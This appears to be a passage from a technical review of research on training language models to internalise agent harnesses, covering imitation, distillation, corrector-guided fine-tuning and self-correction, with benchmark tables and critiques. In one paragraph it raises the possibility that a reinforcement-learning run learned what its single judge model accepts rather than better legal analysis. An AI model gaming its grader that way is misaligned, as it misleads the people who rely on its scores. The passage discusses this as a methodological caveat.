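A Stanford course project from spring 2026 shows how these tests work on long professional tasks. The project investigated how much of a legal harness could be trained into Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. It used a benchmark that *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes as a model of how law firms assign and review work. Each task provides a short instruction and a closed set of documents. In one, the agent must review the contracts behind a fictional $458 million acquisition and write a memo on the risks. The memo has to meet 57 criteria, each graded pass or fail.

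The project's legal harness has four main parts:

- It classifies the request, for example as drafting, comparison or issue-spotting.
- It links each part of the output to a source document.
- It makes the model write structured notes, such as findings and extracted values, before the final document.
- It checks the draft and lets the model repair individual fields without rewriting everything.

The team developed the legal harness through about 200 rounds of automated search while keeping the model's weights fixed. The minimal harness was the benchmark's default, which supplies the task and source details and validates the output but doesn't plan the legal work. Because the documents come with the task, the legal harness's advantage should come mostly from procedure and computation. If so, a good part of it should survive training.

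The team trained on 875 tasks and reserved 188 unrelated ones for the final test, with 11,151 criteria in total. The scores below are the percentage of criteria passed:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Without legal harness | With legal harness | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.29% | 69.14% | |
| Imitation of harness traces | 39.91% | 62.67% | −1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 37.22% | not reported | −11% |
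| On-policy distillation | 45.85% | not reported | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.49% | not reported | 94% |

The harness raised the untrained model's score from 40.29 to 69.14, a gain of 28.85 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.49 without the harness, which is 94% of that gain. Imitation produced no gain without the harness. Putting the harness back raised the imitation-trained model's score by almost 23 points, which confirms that the model had not internalised it. That score was still 6.5 points lower than the untrained model's in the same harness, so imitation seems to have made the model worse at using the procedure it was supposed to learn.

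The project's apparent success, the 94%, may not be transfer from the legal harness. In reinforcement learning, the model made its own attempts in the default harness. The reward was 0.8 times the fraction of criteria passed, plus 0.2 if the attempt passed them all. Neither the attempts nor the reward involved the legal harness, so this run is in effect the control without it, and it beat every method meant to copy that harness. The model may have found a similar procedure by itself, or a different way to satisfy the criteria. Attaching the legal harness to this model would help distinguish these possibilities, as would counting how often its replies link findings to sources or contain structured notes.

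The result also weakens the team's suggestion that the model's limited capacity was the likely bottleneck, because a model of the same size came within two points of the harness on the same measure. The teaching signal looks like the more likely problem here. Size can matter in other settings, and Gai and colleagues could close the gap in their experiments only with a larger model, an easier task or a longer chain of thought.

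Some of the legal harness's gain may have little to do with legal reasoning. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for a better harness for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same benchmark, with the model's weights frozen. The share of criteria passed on 100 held-out tasks rose from 63.4% to 80.1%. During development, the largest single improvement, from 72.8% to 79.2%, came from code that put finished documents in the location the judge checked. A sound memo saved under the wrong filename could score zero. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to save its documents correctly without improving its legal analysis. The Stanford project's default harness already validated outputs, so it may have prevented some of these errors in every condition.

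The result is also in doubt because GPT-5.4-mini both supplied the reward for reinforcement learning and judged the final test, so that run could have taught the model what this judge accepts. This could not have happened in the imitation or distillation runs. Harvey's own protocol, as Vals AI describes it, averages the verdicts of two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Regrading the same documents with those judges would show whether the 94% depends on the choice of judge.

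The figures are also less precise than their reported standard errors suggest. These are about half a point, but they are calculated as if all the criteria were independent, even though each task has about 59 criteria that grade the same work. If any two criteria from the same task had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 58 × 0.1) ≈ 2.6, to about 1.2 points. The slight loss from imitation would then be indistinguishable from no change, and the gap between reinforcement learning and the harness would be about as large as its own standard error.

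None of the 9-billion-parameter systems, with or without the harness, passed every criterion on any of the 188 tasks. The benchmark counts a task as complete only if every criterion is met because, as Grupen and colleagues argue, a report that finds eight of ten risks is materially incomplete. The retained share of 94% therefore refers to gains in partial credit. Harvey, the legal AI company behind the benchmark, also trained a 27-billion-parameter model and reports that the model reached the range of leading closed models. Harvey used a legal harness during that training, so the result doesn't show what the model could do without one.

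The Stanford team also tried the legal harness on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, without training the model. GPT-5.5's score fell from 85.48% to 75.63%, so there was no gain to internalise and the retained share would be meaningless. The team suggests that a harness's complexity should match the model's ability, but the score may also have fallen because the automated search had fitted the harness to Qwen3.5-9B. Hugging Face saw a similar effect when it moved a harness from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to Nemotron-3 Ultra, a model from another family. Repairs to broken tool calls still helped, but written instructions tuned for DeepSeek-V4-Pro hurt performance on tasks that Nemotron-3 Ultra could already finish.

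*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) also suggests that stronger models don't always need less help from a harness. Starace tested five models in three harnesses on questions for general AI assistants, and predicted in advance that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness. But on the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, gained more from the structured harnesses than Anthropic's smaller models did.

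## How training moves a harness's behaviour into the weights

The Stanford legal agent's retained share ranged from −11% to 94% depending on how the team trained it, so a poor result may come from the training method rather than the harness. Methods for copying a harness differ mainly in where the training text comes from. In imitation, all of it comes from harness runs. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own replies and a teacher scores them. *Harness-Zero*, published in September 2026, combines the two by having a stronger model correct each action the student proposes.

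### Imitating a harness's traces

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning of a student model on a harness's traces, usually only those of successful runs. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the student gave it, so training makes the student more likely to write what the model inside the harness wrote. The student never acts during this training, which causes two problems.

One problem with training on traces is that they don't show the student how to recover from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines points out that these mistakes compound, because each one can take the student further from anything it saw in training. Suppose a student goes wrong on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task. On average, it spends about one step off course if it recovers immediately, and about 37 if it can't recover.

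*Harness-Zero*, by Ye, Lu and colleagues, reports signs of this in Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning on runs by the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. On spreadsheet tasks, the student's success rate fell from 31% to 20%. It repeated an identical command at least five times in 13% of spreadsheet tests and 21% of tests spanning several apps. When trained on corrected versions of its own attempts, it did so in 0% and 1%. The paper doesn't report how often the untrained model repeated commands this way, so these repetition figures compare only the two training methods.

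The other problem is that a trace records actions from the harness's action space (the tools and commands available there), so the student may learn to call tools it will not have. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested a milder change. They renamed the actions in 16 test environments but kept the tasks, the actions' effects and their written descriptions. AgentLM-14B, which had trained on traces from a simulated online shop called WebShop, scored 61.2 there with the original names but 4.4 and 3.1 with two sets of new names. In the failures they examined, trained agents kept trying to use the old names. GPT-3.5, the untrained comparison, improved from 46.0 to 56.4 and 50.5. But renaming can hurt other models too. GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with one of the two sets.

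Imitation can leave a model worse than it was before training. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51 with the original names in the game, but lowered its average score from 49.5 to 37 with new names.

The evidence from coding agents is more mixed. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested models in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, had been trained on traces from the OpenHands harness. It solved 52.6% of the issues in OpenHands, 44.2% in Claude Code, 37.6% in a minimal harness and 8.4% in OpenCode, which could not parse most of the model's tool calls. *DCAS* attributes such drops largely to planning conventions that the model learned from its training harness.

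However, the untrained model solved 29.0% in OpenHands and only 8.0% in the minimal harness. Training added about 24 points in OpenHands, which supplied the traces, and about 30 in the minimal harness. Much of what this model learned was therefore not tied to OpenHands. Another model trained on OpenHands traces, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, gained 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in the minimal harness. Training on a mixture of trace formats does not guarantee transfer either. One model trained this way scored about 51% in two of the harnesses but 26% and 16% in the others.

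Thangarajah and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7, in Claude Code. Each run contained a plan followed by its execution. The fine-tuned model's score rose by 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in the minimal harness and 1.6 in OpenCode, so some of the gain from imitation carried over to other harnesses, but most did not. The researchers did not train a comparison model on GLM-4.7's runs without the planning phase, so the part that carried over may come from GLM-4.7's general skill rather than from the planning.

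The action-space problem was most severe in retrosynthesis, the task of finding ingredients that can make a given chemical. In *Harness-Zero*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 62% of the training tasks inside a specialised chemistry harness. Training on those runs lowered the student's score in the minimal harness from 12% to 3%. The student kept calling chemistry tools that the minimal harness lacked, and many of its attempts ran out of turns. The action-space problem could also explain the legal agent's failed imitation run, but so could the other problem.

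### Scoring the student's own replies

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) addressed the first problem by having the teacher assess each token the student writes, including the erroneous ones. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) used one model as both teacher and student, giving a verified solution only to the copy acting as teacher. Zhao and colleagues replaced that solution with the context a harness builds.

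In this method, the student first answers the bare question. For the x¹⁰ problem, it might write that the pair (2, 8) occurs once. The harness also runs on the same question, and its planner, which is given the reference solution, writes an outline. A copy of the original model then receives the question, the outline and the student's reply, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in the reply. Because the outline distinguishes (2, 8) from (8, 2), this copy should give "once" a lower probability than the student did. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, although the student is never given the outline.

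The loss is:

```
L(θ) = E_x E_ŷ [ (1/|ŷ|) Σ_n KL( p_θ̃(· | C, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_θ(· | x, ŷ_<n) ) ]

C = C[ H_θ(x, z(x)) ]
```

- x is a training question, and E_x is the average over questions.
- ŷ is a reply that the student writes from x alone, and E_ŷ is the average over such replies. |ŷ| is the length of the reply in tokens, and ŷ_<n is the part before token n.
- θ stands for the student's current weights and θ̃ for the original weights, which stay frozen.
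- p_θ(· | x, ŷ_<n) is the student's distribution over the next token, and p_θ̃(· | C, ŷ_<n) is the teacher's.
- z(x) is the privileged input, such as the reference solution.
- H_θ is the harness, whose calls use the student's current weights, and C is the context it has built by its last call.
- KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), summed over every possible next token a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if P and Q are identical.

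Dividing by |ŷ| gives a long reply the same total weight as a short one. Training treats C and the sampled reply as fixed and adjusts only the student's probabilities. The planner uses the student's current weights, so the outlines can improve as the student does. The frozen teacher keeps the scoring stable.

In plan-then-solve, C contains only the question and the outline. The solver's finished derivation doesn't appear in the loss, although Zhao and colleagues also describe the harness's own runs as the student's targets. The student learns how the original model would continue the student's text if given the outline. This avoids the action-space problem because the student never copies a tool call from the harness.

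The formula above is forward KL by the usual convention, which Thinking Machines follows and in which reverse KL is KL(student ‖ teacher). *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the method of *Self-Distilled Reasoner* as forward KL. Zhao and colleagues, however, call this divergence reverse KL.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when a harness introduces behaviour that the student rarely shows. Suppose that at some point in a reply, the teacher has a 20% probability of beginning a check and the student 0.1%, and that the two agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Forward KL is then 1.27 bits and reverse KL is 0.31 bits, so forward KL penalises the missing check about four times as heavily. Thinking Machines makes the related point that reverse KL selects among behaviours the student might already show, whereas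 supervised fine-tuning, which uses forward KL, can add new ones. Even with forward KL, the student must start some checks itself before the teacher can score how it carries them out.

In an example of token-by-token scoring from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher model penalises the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it.

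Zhao and colleagues never give the student the harness during training, whereas other methods gradually remove written skills or the chain of thought.

### How much the hidden context teaches

Hossain and colleagues prove that the student can at best learn the teacher's predictions averaged over the outlines the planner might have written. They point out that this can make the student less certain on the predictions where the hidden context helps the teacher most.

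*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that the remaining loss is harmful as well as useless. This loss keeps pushing the student to reproduce the effects of text that isn't in its prompt, so traces of that text may appear in its replies. The classification model that cited past cases when its prompt contained none may be an example.

The hidden context may not even change the teacher's predictions much. Adhinarta and colleagues re-examined *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, in which the teacher, unlike the student, was given the reference solution and ran in a "thinking" mode that makes Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer. They found that the solution barely changed the teacher's token probabilities, and that copying the thinking mode accounted for much more of the gain.

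Hossain and colleagues found a large effect specifically on Qwen3-1.7B's failed attempts, where a reference solution gave the model a 40-point advantage. The advantage disappeared when the reference was empty or unrelated, so it came from the solution's content. The two findings are compatible if a solution changes only a few tokens, mostly after a mistake. For harnesses, the natural control is a teacher given no outline or solution. Zhao and colleagues don't report this control, so some of their gain may come from training on the original model's own predictions.

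Adhinarta and colleagues also found that self-distillation can fail to generalise. They studied a method called SDPO, whose teacher sees one of the student's successful attempts and any error messages. SDPO's published coding results came from the same problems used in training, with half of each problem's test cases held back. Adhinarta and colleagues instead kept some problems out of training. After 200 steps of SDPO, Qwen3-8B's score rose by 23.1 points on the training problems and by 18.4 points on held-back test cases for those problems, but fell by 2.5 points on new problems. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised the score on new problems by 3.7 points.

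Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on chemistry questions lowered its average accuracy in four other areas by 16.6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 1.6. A test of internalisation therefore needs new problems and, ideally, new subjects. SDPO's teacher has no harness, so harness distillation may not fail in the same way.

Adhinarta and colleagues also describe an ideal teacher. Let π(y) be the probability that the student writes reply y, let R(y) be 1 if the reply is correct and 0 otherwise, and let β be a positive number. The ideal teacher gives each reply a probability proportional to π(y) · exp(R(y)/β), which is the student's distribution with correct replies made more probable. They prove that training the student to copy this teacher moves its weights in exactly the same direction as reinforcement learning on R.

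On Qwen3 models, the updates from SDPO and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* were less aligned than reinforcement learning's updates with the direction that would improve performance on new problems, and they often pointed away from it. A developer could run the same comparison on a harness-based teacher before paying for a full training run.

### Correcting the student in its own action space

*Harness-Zero* deals with the action-space problem by translating the harness into guidance. Ye and colleagues began with a minimal harness that gives Qwen3.5-9B a single tool, a command line. For each of three kinds of task, they ran the model on training tasks, and AI agents studied its failures and added tools, written skills, notes and guard code to the harness. After three rounds, they rewrote each specialised harness as private guidance for a corrector, GPT-5.6 Sol.

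One piece of guard code shows how the translation works. Spreadsheet tasks often come with a few cells already filled in as examples, and the model tended to overwrite them. In the specialised harness, a program compares the original and edited files when the model tries to finish, and rejects the attempt if an example has changed. The corrector cannot open the student's files, so it follows guidance to look for such a comparison in the student's visible record. If there isn't one, it replaces the student's final message with a command that writes and runs a comparison script. The command and its output become part of the record, so the student can learn to run the check itself.

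When the corrector replaces a step, it makes the smallest change that follows the guidance. It has no access to solutions or test results. Each replacement must read like the student's own reasoning and use only information available to the student. The corrector can make at most five replacements per run.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 487 of these runs for spreadsheets, 282 for app tasks and 500 for retrosynthesis. When part of a replacement's reasoning read as if a reviewer had written it, they excluded that passage from the loss. They ran the final test without the specialised harness, the guidance or the corrector.

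Across the three kinds of task, the untrained model averaged 23.3% in the minimal harness and 41.7% in the specialised ones. The trained models, one for each kind of task, averaged 44.3% in the minimal harness.

| | Spreadsheets | Tasks across several apps | Retrosynthesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points the harness added before training | 8.0 | 21.4 | 26.0 | 18.4 |
| Points training added without the harness | 13.0 | 32.1 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
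| Retained share | 163% | 150% | 69% | 114% |
| Lead over training on the model's own successes (points) | 13.0 | 8.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 |
| Share of training text written by the corrector | 49.5% | 13.4% | 94.1% | |

The trained models also read 27% to 87% fewer tokens per task than the untrained model in its specialised harness, and wrote 29% to 76% fewer. A single model trained on all the runs together averaged 35.8%, a retained share of 68%. It did slightly better than the specialist on spreadsheets but much worse on the other two kinds of task.

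Ye and colleagues conclude that models internalise procedure more easily than deep domain knowledge. The spreadsheet and app harnesses mostly encode routines such as inspecting the current state, making a limited change and checking it. The chemistry harness also supplies facts about which reactions are likely, and code that generates candidate ingredients.

The retained shares fit this explanation, but the control trained on the model's own successes showed that much of the 150% on app tasks came from practice. The lead over that control, which measures the gain from the harness's guidance, was largest on retrosynthesis, at 16 points.

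### What made the corrections work

For retrosynthesis, Ye and colleagues trained a separate student on each of six sets of 500 runs. The sets differed only in how the runs were produced. They kept failed runs as well as successful ones and tested every student in the minimal harness. The untrained model scored 12%.

| Source of the training runs | Success on the training tasks | Student's test score |
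|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B in the specialised harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, corrected without guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, corrected with the right answer in view | 98.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, corrected with the harness's guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

A corrector that knew the answer produced almost perfect runs, yet its student gained only three points. Ye and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer encourages shortcuts that don't generalise. The corrector can steer a run to the right chemical without showing how the student could find it by itself. The harness's guidance contained no answers, but it led the corrector to demonstrate a repeatable method of listing candidate ingredients, testing each set and then choosing.

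They also credit the method's success to starting from the student's own attempts. That explanation is weak for retrosynthesis, where the corrector replaced 88% of the steps and wrote 94% of the text. The student trained mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol's work, as in the first row of the table, but this time the work followed the guidance. A useful further experiment would have GPT-5.6 Sol solve the tasks alone in the minimal harness, with the guidance in its prompt, and train a student on that work. If that student also reached about 30%, step-by-step correction would be unnecessary for this task.

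Ye and colleagues used automatic detectors to measure the 82.3% average recovery of 28 harness behaviours. They turned the rules in each specialised harness into programs that search a record for a particular action, such as reopening a saved file to check it. They kept a behaviour only if, on at least ten test tasks, the untrained model showed it in the specialised harness but not in the minimal one. They then scored the trained model on those tasks.

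Average recovery was 89% for the six retrosynthesis behaviours, 85% for the 18 spreadsheet behaviours and only 58% for the four app behaviours. On app tasks, for example, the model fetched every page of a long list in 21 of 53 cases. Recovery was lowest on the app tasks, where the model's retained share was 150%, which again suggests that practice produced much of that gain. In retrosynthesis, the model recovered most of the behaviours but still scored below the harness, which supports the view that the model lacked the harness's chemical knowledge or its candidate-generating code.

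The 82.3% recovery rate has no control, however. Ye and colleagues chose tasks where the untrained model had failed to show a behaviour in one run, so its recovery rate on them is zero by definition. It would probably show some of those behaviours by chance in a second run. They also didn't apply the detectors to the model trained on its own successes.

The test sets are small, with 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 groups of app tasks and 100 retrosynthesis tasks, each run once. If the runs are independent, the 18-point gain in retrosynthesis is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The trained model scored eight points below the harness, but that gap is only slightly larger than its standard error and could be due to chance. The model's five-point lead on spreadsheets is less than one standard error, though two further training runs also beat the harness.

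The method also depends on a strong corrector. On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 50% of the retrosynthesis test tasks in the minimal harness, about four times as many as Qwen3.5-9B. The control without guidance shows that correction by a stronger model isn't enough, but not whether a weaker corrector could apply the guidance. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B corrected its own steps with the guidance, without training, it scored 36%, compared with 48% when it used the specialised harness directly. Without the guidance, its corrections lowered its score from 16% to 12%.

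Finally, *Harness-Zero* doesn't test whether the trained model can do without tools, because the model still has a command line. For example, one recovered behaviour is checking chemical structures with RDKit, a chemistry software package. The model did this in all 60 selected cases. It had learned to call RDKit from the command line when the specialised tool was gone, but RDKit still did the calculation.

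## Planning, decomposition and self-checking

Planning a solution, splitting a problem into parts and checking a draft require no tools or outside documents, so a model trained on these procedures should be able to keep most of their benefit without the harness. Experiments support this for a few simple procedures. The evidence for planning is weaker than it first appears. Self-checking often lowered the scores of models without this training, and in those cases there was no gain to internalise.

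### Compressing a procedure into a direct answer

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested four prompting procedures on Llama-2-70B-chat. They ran each procedure, discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned the same model to give the procedure's final answer directly. They selected the training answers by consistency, without an answer key. For questions with a single right answer, they ran the procedure several times and kept the most common answer. For judging tasks, they kept a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two candidates.

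Rephrase and Respond makes the model restate the question in more detail before answering it. System 2 Attention makes it rewrite the prompt to remove biased or irrelevant material. Branch-Solve-Merge splits up the task of judging which of two replies is better. The model lists criteria, scores the replies on each one separately and averages the scores. The fourth procedure was chain of thought, applied to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

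| Procedure and task (% correct, or % agreement with human judges) | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, with procedure | Trained, direct answer | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 469% |
| Rephrasing: tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 93% |
| Removing bias: trivia with misleading prompts | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 122% |
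| Branch-Solve-Merge: judging replies | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 154% |
| Chain of thought: word problems | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | −1% |

Rephrasing explains only part of the 98% score on last letters, a task where "Edgar Bob" should give "rb". As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, and it scored 69.5%. Practice on consistent answers accounts for 39.5 of the 68 points gained, and rephrasing for at most the other 28.5. On coin flips, the control scored 54.5%, slightly below the untrained model, so the gain there depended on rephrasing.

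Even on coin flips, the model may not have learned a way of reasoning. Adding hints such as "flip means reverse" to the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 56.1% to 66.8%, about half the gain from rephrasing. Rephrasing seems to have helped partly by clarifying the ambiguous word "flip".

Computation fell most on the judging task. Branch-Solve-Merge wrote about 2,100 tokens per comparison, and the trained model wrote four. The trained model also beat the procedure by 72.4% to 64.5% on MT-bench, a second set of comparisons it had not trained on. On the first set, the share of verdicts that changed when the replies swapped places fell from 30.4% under the procedure to 12.2% under the trained model. The filter probably caused much of that fall, since it removed every training example in which the verdict had changed.

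The model did not internalise chain of thought. After training, it wrote 18 tokens per word problem, against 270 with chain of thought, but it scored 7%, no better than the untrained model did when its prompt contained eight solved examples without reasoning. Wrong training answers can't explain this, since about 57% of the answers were right, and a model that had learned to reproduce them would have scored far higher. A likelier reason is that the model lacked computation, because a word problem takes several calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a short direct answer leaves no room for them.

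Other training methods may do better. Yu and colleagues note that removing the written steps gradually works much better than removing them all at once, although the resulting models still fall short of explicit chain of thought. The starting model matters too. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that models trained for long reasoning can compress their own reasoning, solving hard problems with almost as little computation as answering directly. The performance of ordinary language models collapsed when they had to rely on their own reasoning in this way.

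### Planning before solving

Yu and colleagues removed the intermediate text along with the procedure, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed only the program, so their trained model can still write out its reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems, using the plan-then-solve harness to build the teacher's context. They tested it on two years of the AIME competition, a sample of OlympiadBench (a collection of olympiad-level problems) and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

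| Score (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One attempt per problem (pass@1)** | | | | | |
| Untrained, alone | 23.33 | 16.67 | 55.88 | 6.67 | 25.64 |
| Untrained, in the harness | 40.00 | 40.00 | 64.71 | 29.17 | 43.47 |
| **Best of eight attempts (pass@8)** | | | | | |
| Reinforcement learning, no harness | 83.33 | 60.00 | 77.94 | 45.00 | 66.57 |
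| Teacher that saw the solution | 80.00 | 63.33 | 80.88 | 42.50 | 66.68 |
| Harness-trained, alone | 79.17 | 61.67 | 83.82 | 53.33 | 69.50 |
| Harness-trained, in the harness | 80.00 | 63.33 | 79.85 | 53.33 | 69.13 |

The table can't support the claim by Zhao and colleagues that training recovered essentially all of the harness's gain, because its two halves use different measures. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@8 on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The model's average pass@1 of 25.6% before training is therefore compatible with a pass@8 anywhere from 25.6%, if it always solves some problems and never solves the rest, to about 91%, if every problem has the same p. The trained model's pass@8 of 69.5% falls inside this range, so the table doesn't even show that training raised pass@8.

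The same calculation in reverse puts the trained model's pass@1 between 13.8% and 69.5%. That range includes both the untrained model's score and the harness's, so these figures aren't enough to calculate the share of the harness's gain that the trained model retained. Measuring the trained model's pass@1 directly would make that calculation possible.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is fairer, because both trained models have pass@8 scores. The harness-trained model leads by 2.93 points on average. It is 8.3 points ahead on HMMT but 4.2 behind on AIME 2024. Each competition has 30 problems, so the lead on HMMT amounts to two or three problems and the deficit on AIME to about one. Zhao and colleagues averaged four runs, which reduces the noise from sampling replies but not from having so few problems.

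They also tested every ten steps during 150 steps of training and reported each method's best score. Reporting the best score probably favours the method whose teacher saw the reference solution, because its students' replies became much shorter after about 40 steps and their scores then fell. The harness-trained model stayed stable. A plan may therefore be a steadier teaching signal than a finished solution, even if the best scores are close.

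Zhao and colleagues also found that training improved the pass rate by 84.6% on problems that the untrained model had solved only inside the harness. But a problem can enter this group by luck, if the model happens to fail alone and succeed with a plan, and its pass rate would then rise in a second run even without training. The comparison on hard problems is more convincing because it includes the controls. On problems that the untrained model solved less than 34% of the time, the harness-trained model gained 22.9%, more than the model trained by reinforcement learning or the one whose teacher saw the solution did.

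On the x¹⁰ problem, the harness reached the right answer in four of eight runs at step 80 of training, even though its planner could see the reference solution. The student trained with this harness did better, answering correctly in seven of eight attempts.

Two omissions limit what we can conclude about internalisation. As with classification, Zhao and colleagues didn't test the model trained by reinforcement learning with the harness, so the harness might have stopped helping that model too. They also don't report whether they used Qwen3-8B's thinking mode. The untrained model scored 23% on AIME 2024, which leaves a lot of room for an outside plan to help, and a model that already reasoned at length might have gained less from one.

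### When a model can gain from checking itself

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a. It then judges whether its answer is right, with probability j of judging correctly, and switches if it thinks the answer is wrong. The final answer is right exactly when the judgement is right, so accuracy moves from a to j. The check therefore helps only if j is greater than a, meaning that the model judges its answers more accurately than it produces them.

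On most tasks, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one. Let r be the probability that a round of checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, and h the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

This is positive only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right half the time gains if r exceeds h. A model that is right 95.5% of the time gains only if r is more than 21 times h, because it has about 21 right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair.

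A harness that discards a rejected answer and samples a new one can work with a less accurate check. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, and the check rejects wrong answers with probability d and right ones with probability f. One retry then changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(d − f), so any check that rejects wrong answers more often than right ones raises accuracy a little.

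Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a loop in which the model answers, reviews its answer and then answers again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K was 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Llama-2-70B-chat fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on GSM8K about three-quarters of the time, but it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than a wrong answer to a right one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

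Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar loops, some of which used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Guessing among the options not yet ruled out would have raised the score to 87.9% in two rounds. Almost all of the gain could therefore have come from the answer key, which makes the gain informational. Without the key, one round of checking cut the score to 38.1%.

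Other loops did well because their later prompts contained task instructions that the first prompt lacked. On a constrained writing task, Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt. A single attempt then scored 81.8, and adding the checking loop lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine replies per problem, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote.

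### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models to make better use of a second attempt. The harness is a second prompt, which warns that the first solution might contain an error and asks the model to correct it if so. The prompt doesn't reveal whether there is an error. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems from a benchmark called MATH:

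| Score (%) | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning for self-correction | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitation failed here for much the same reason as it did with harness traces. The fine-tuned model became better at correcting a fixed set of errors made by the original model, but worse at correcting its own. It also learned to leave most answers unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues added examples in which both answers were right, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts and never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

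Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers has a similar weakness. The model can get a high reward by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it, which is easier to learn than correction. Kumar and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first stage, they reward only the second answer and penalise the model if its first answer drifts from what the original model would write. In the second stage, they reward both answers and add a bonus, α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and α is a positive constant. The bonus adds α to the total reward when the model corrects a wrong answer and subtracts α when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

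In one printed example, the trained model has to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces 8 with 1, gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and correctly answers 3.

Such repairs account for little of the improvement on MATH. Before training, the second attempt lowered the score by 11.2 points, and after training it raised the score by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, most of the improvement came from repairs. Without running any code, the trained version of Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 15.2% of all answers, up from 7.9%, and its score rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

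Kumar and colleagues kept the harness, and a program still sends the second prompt at test time. Their model learned to use the checking loop and gained more from it after training than before, whereas a model that had internalised the loop would gain less. The loop's advantage over a single call is also modest. The model trained on single answers scored 61.8% in one call, 2.6 points below the self-correcting model's score after two, and the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points.

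### How rewards bring out planning and checking

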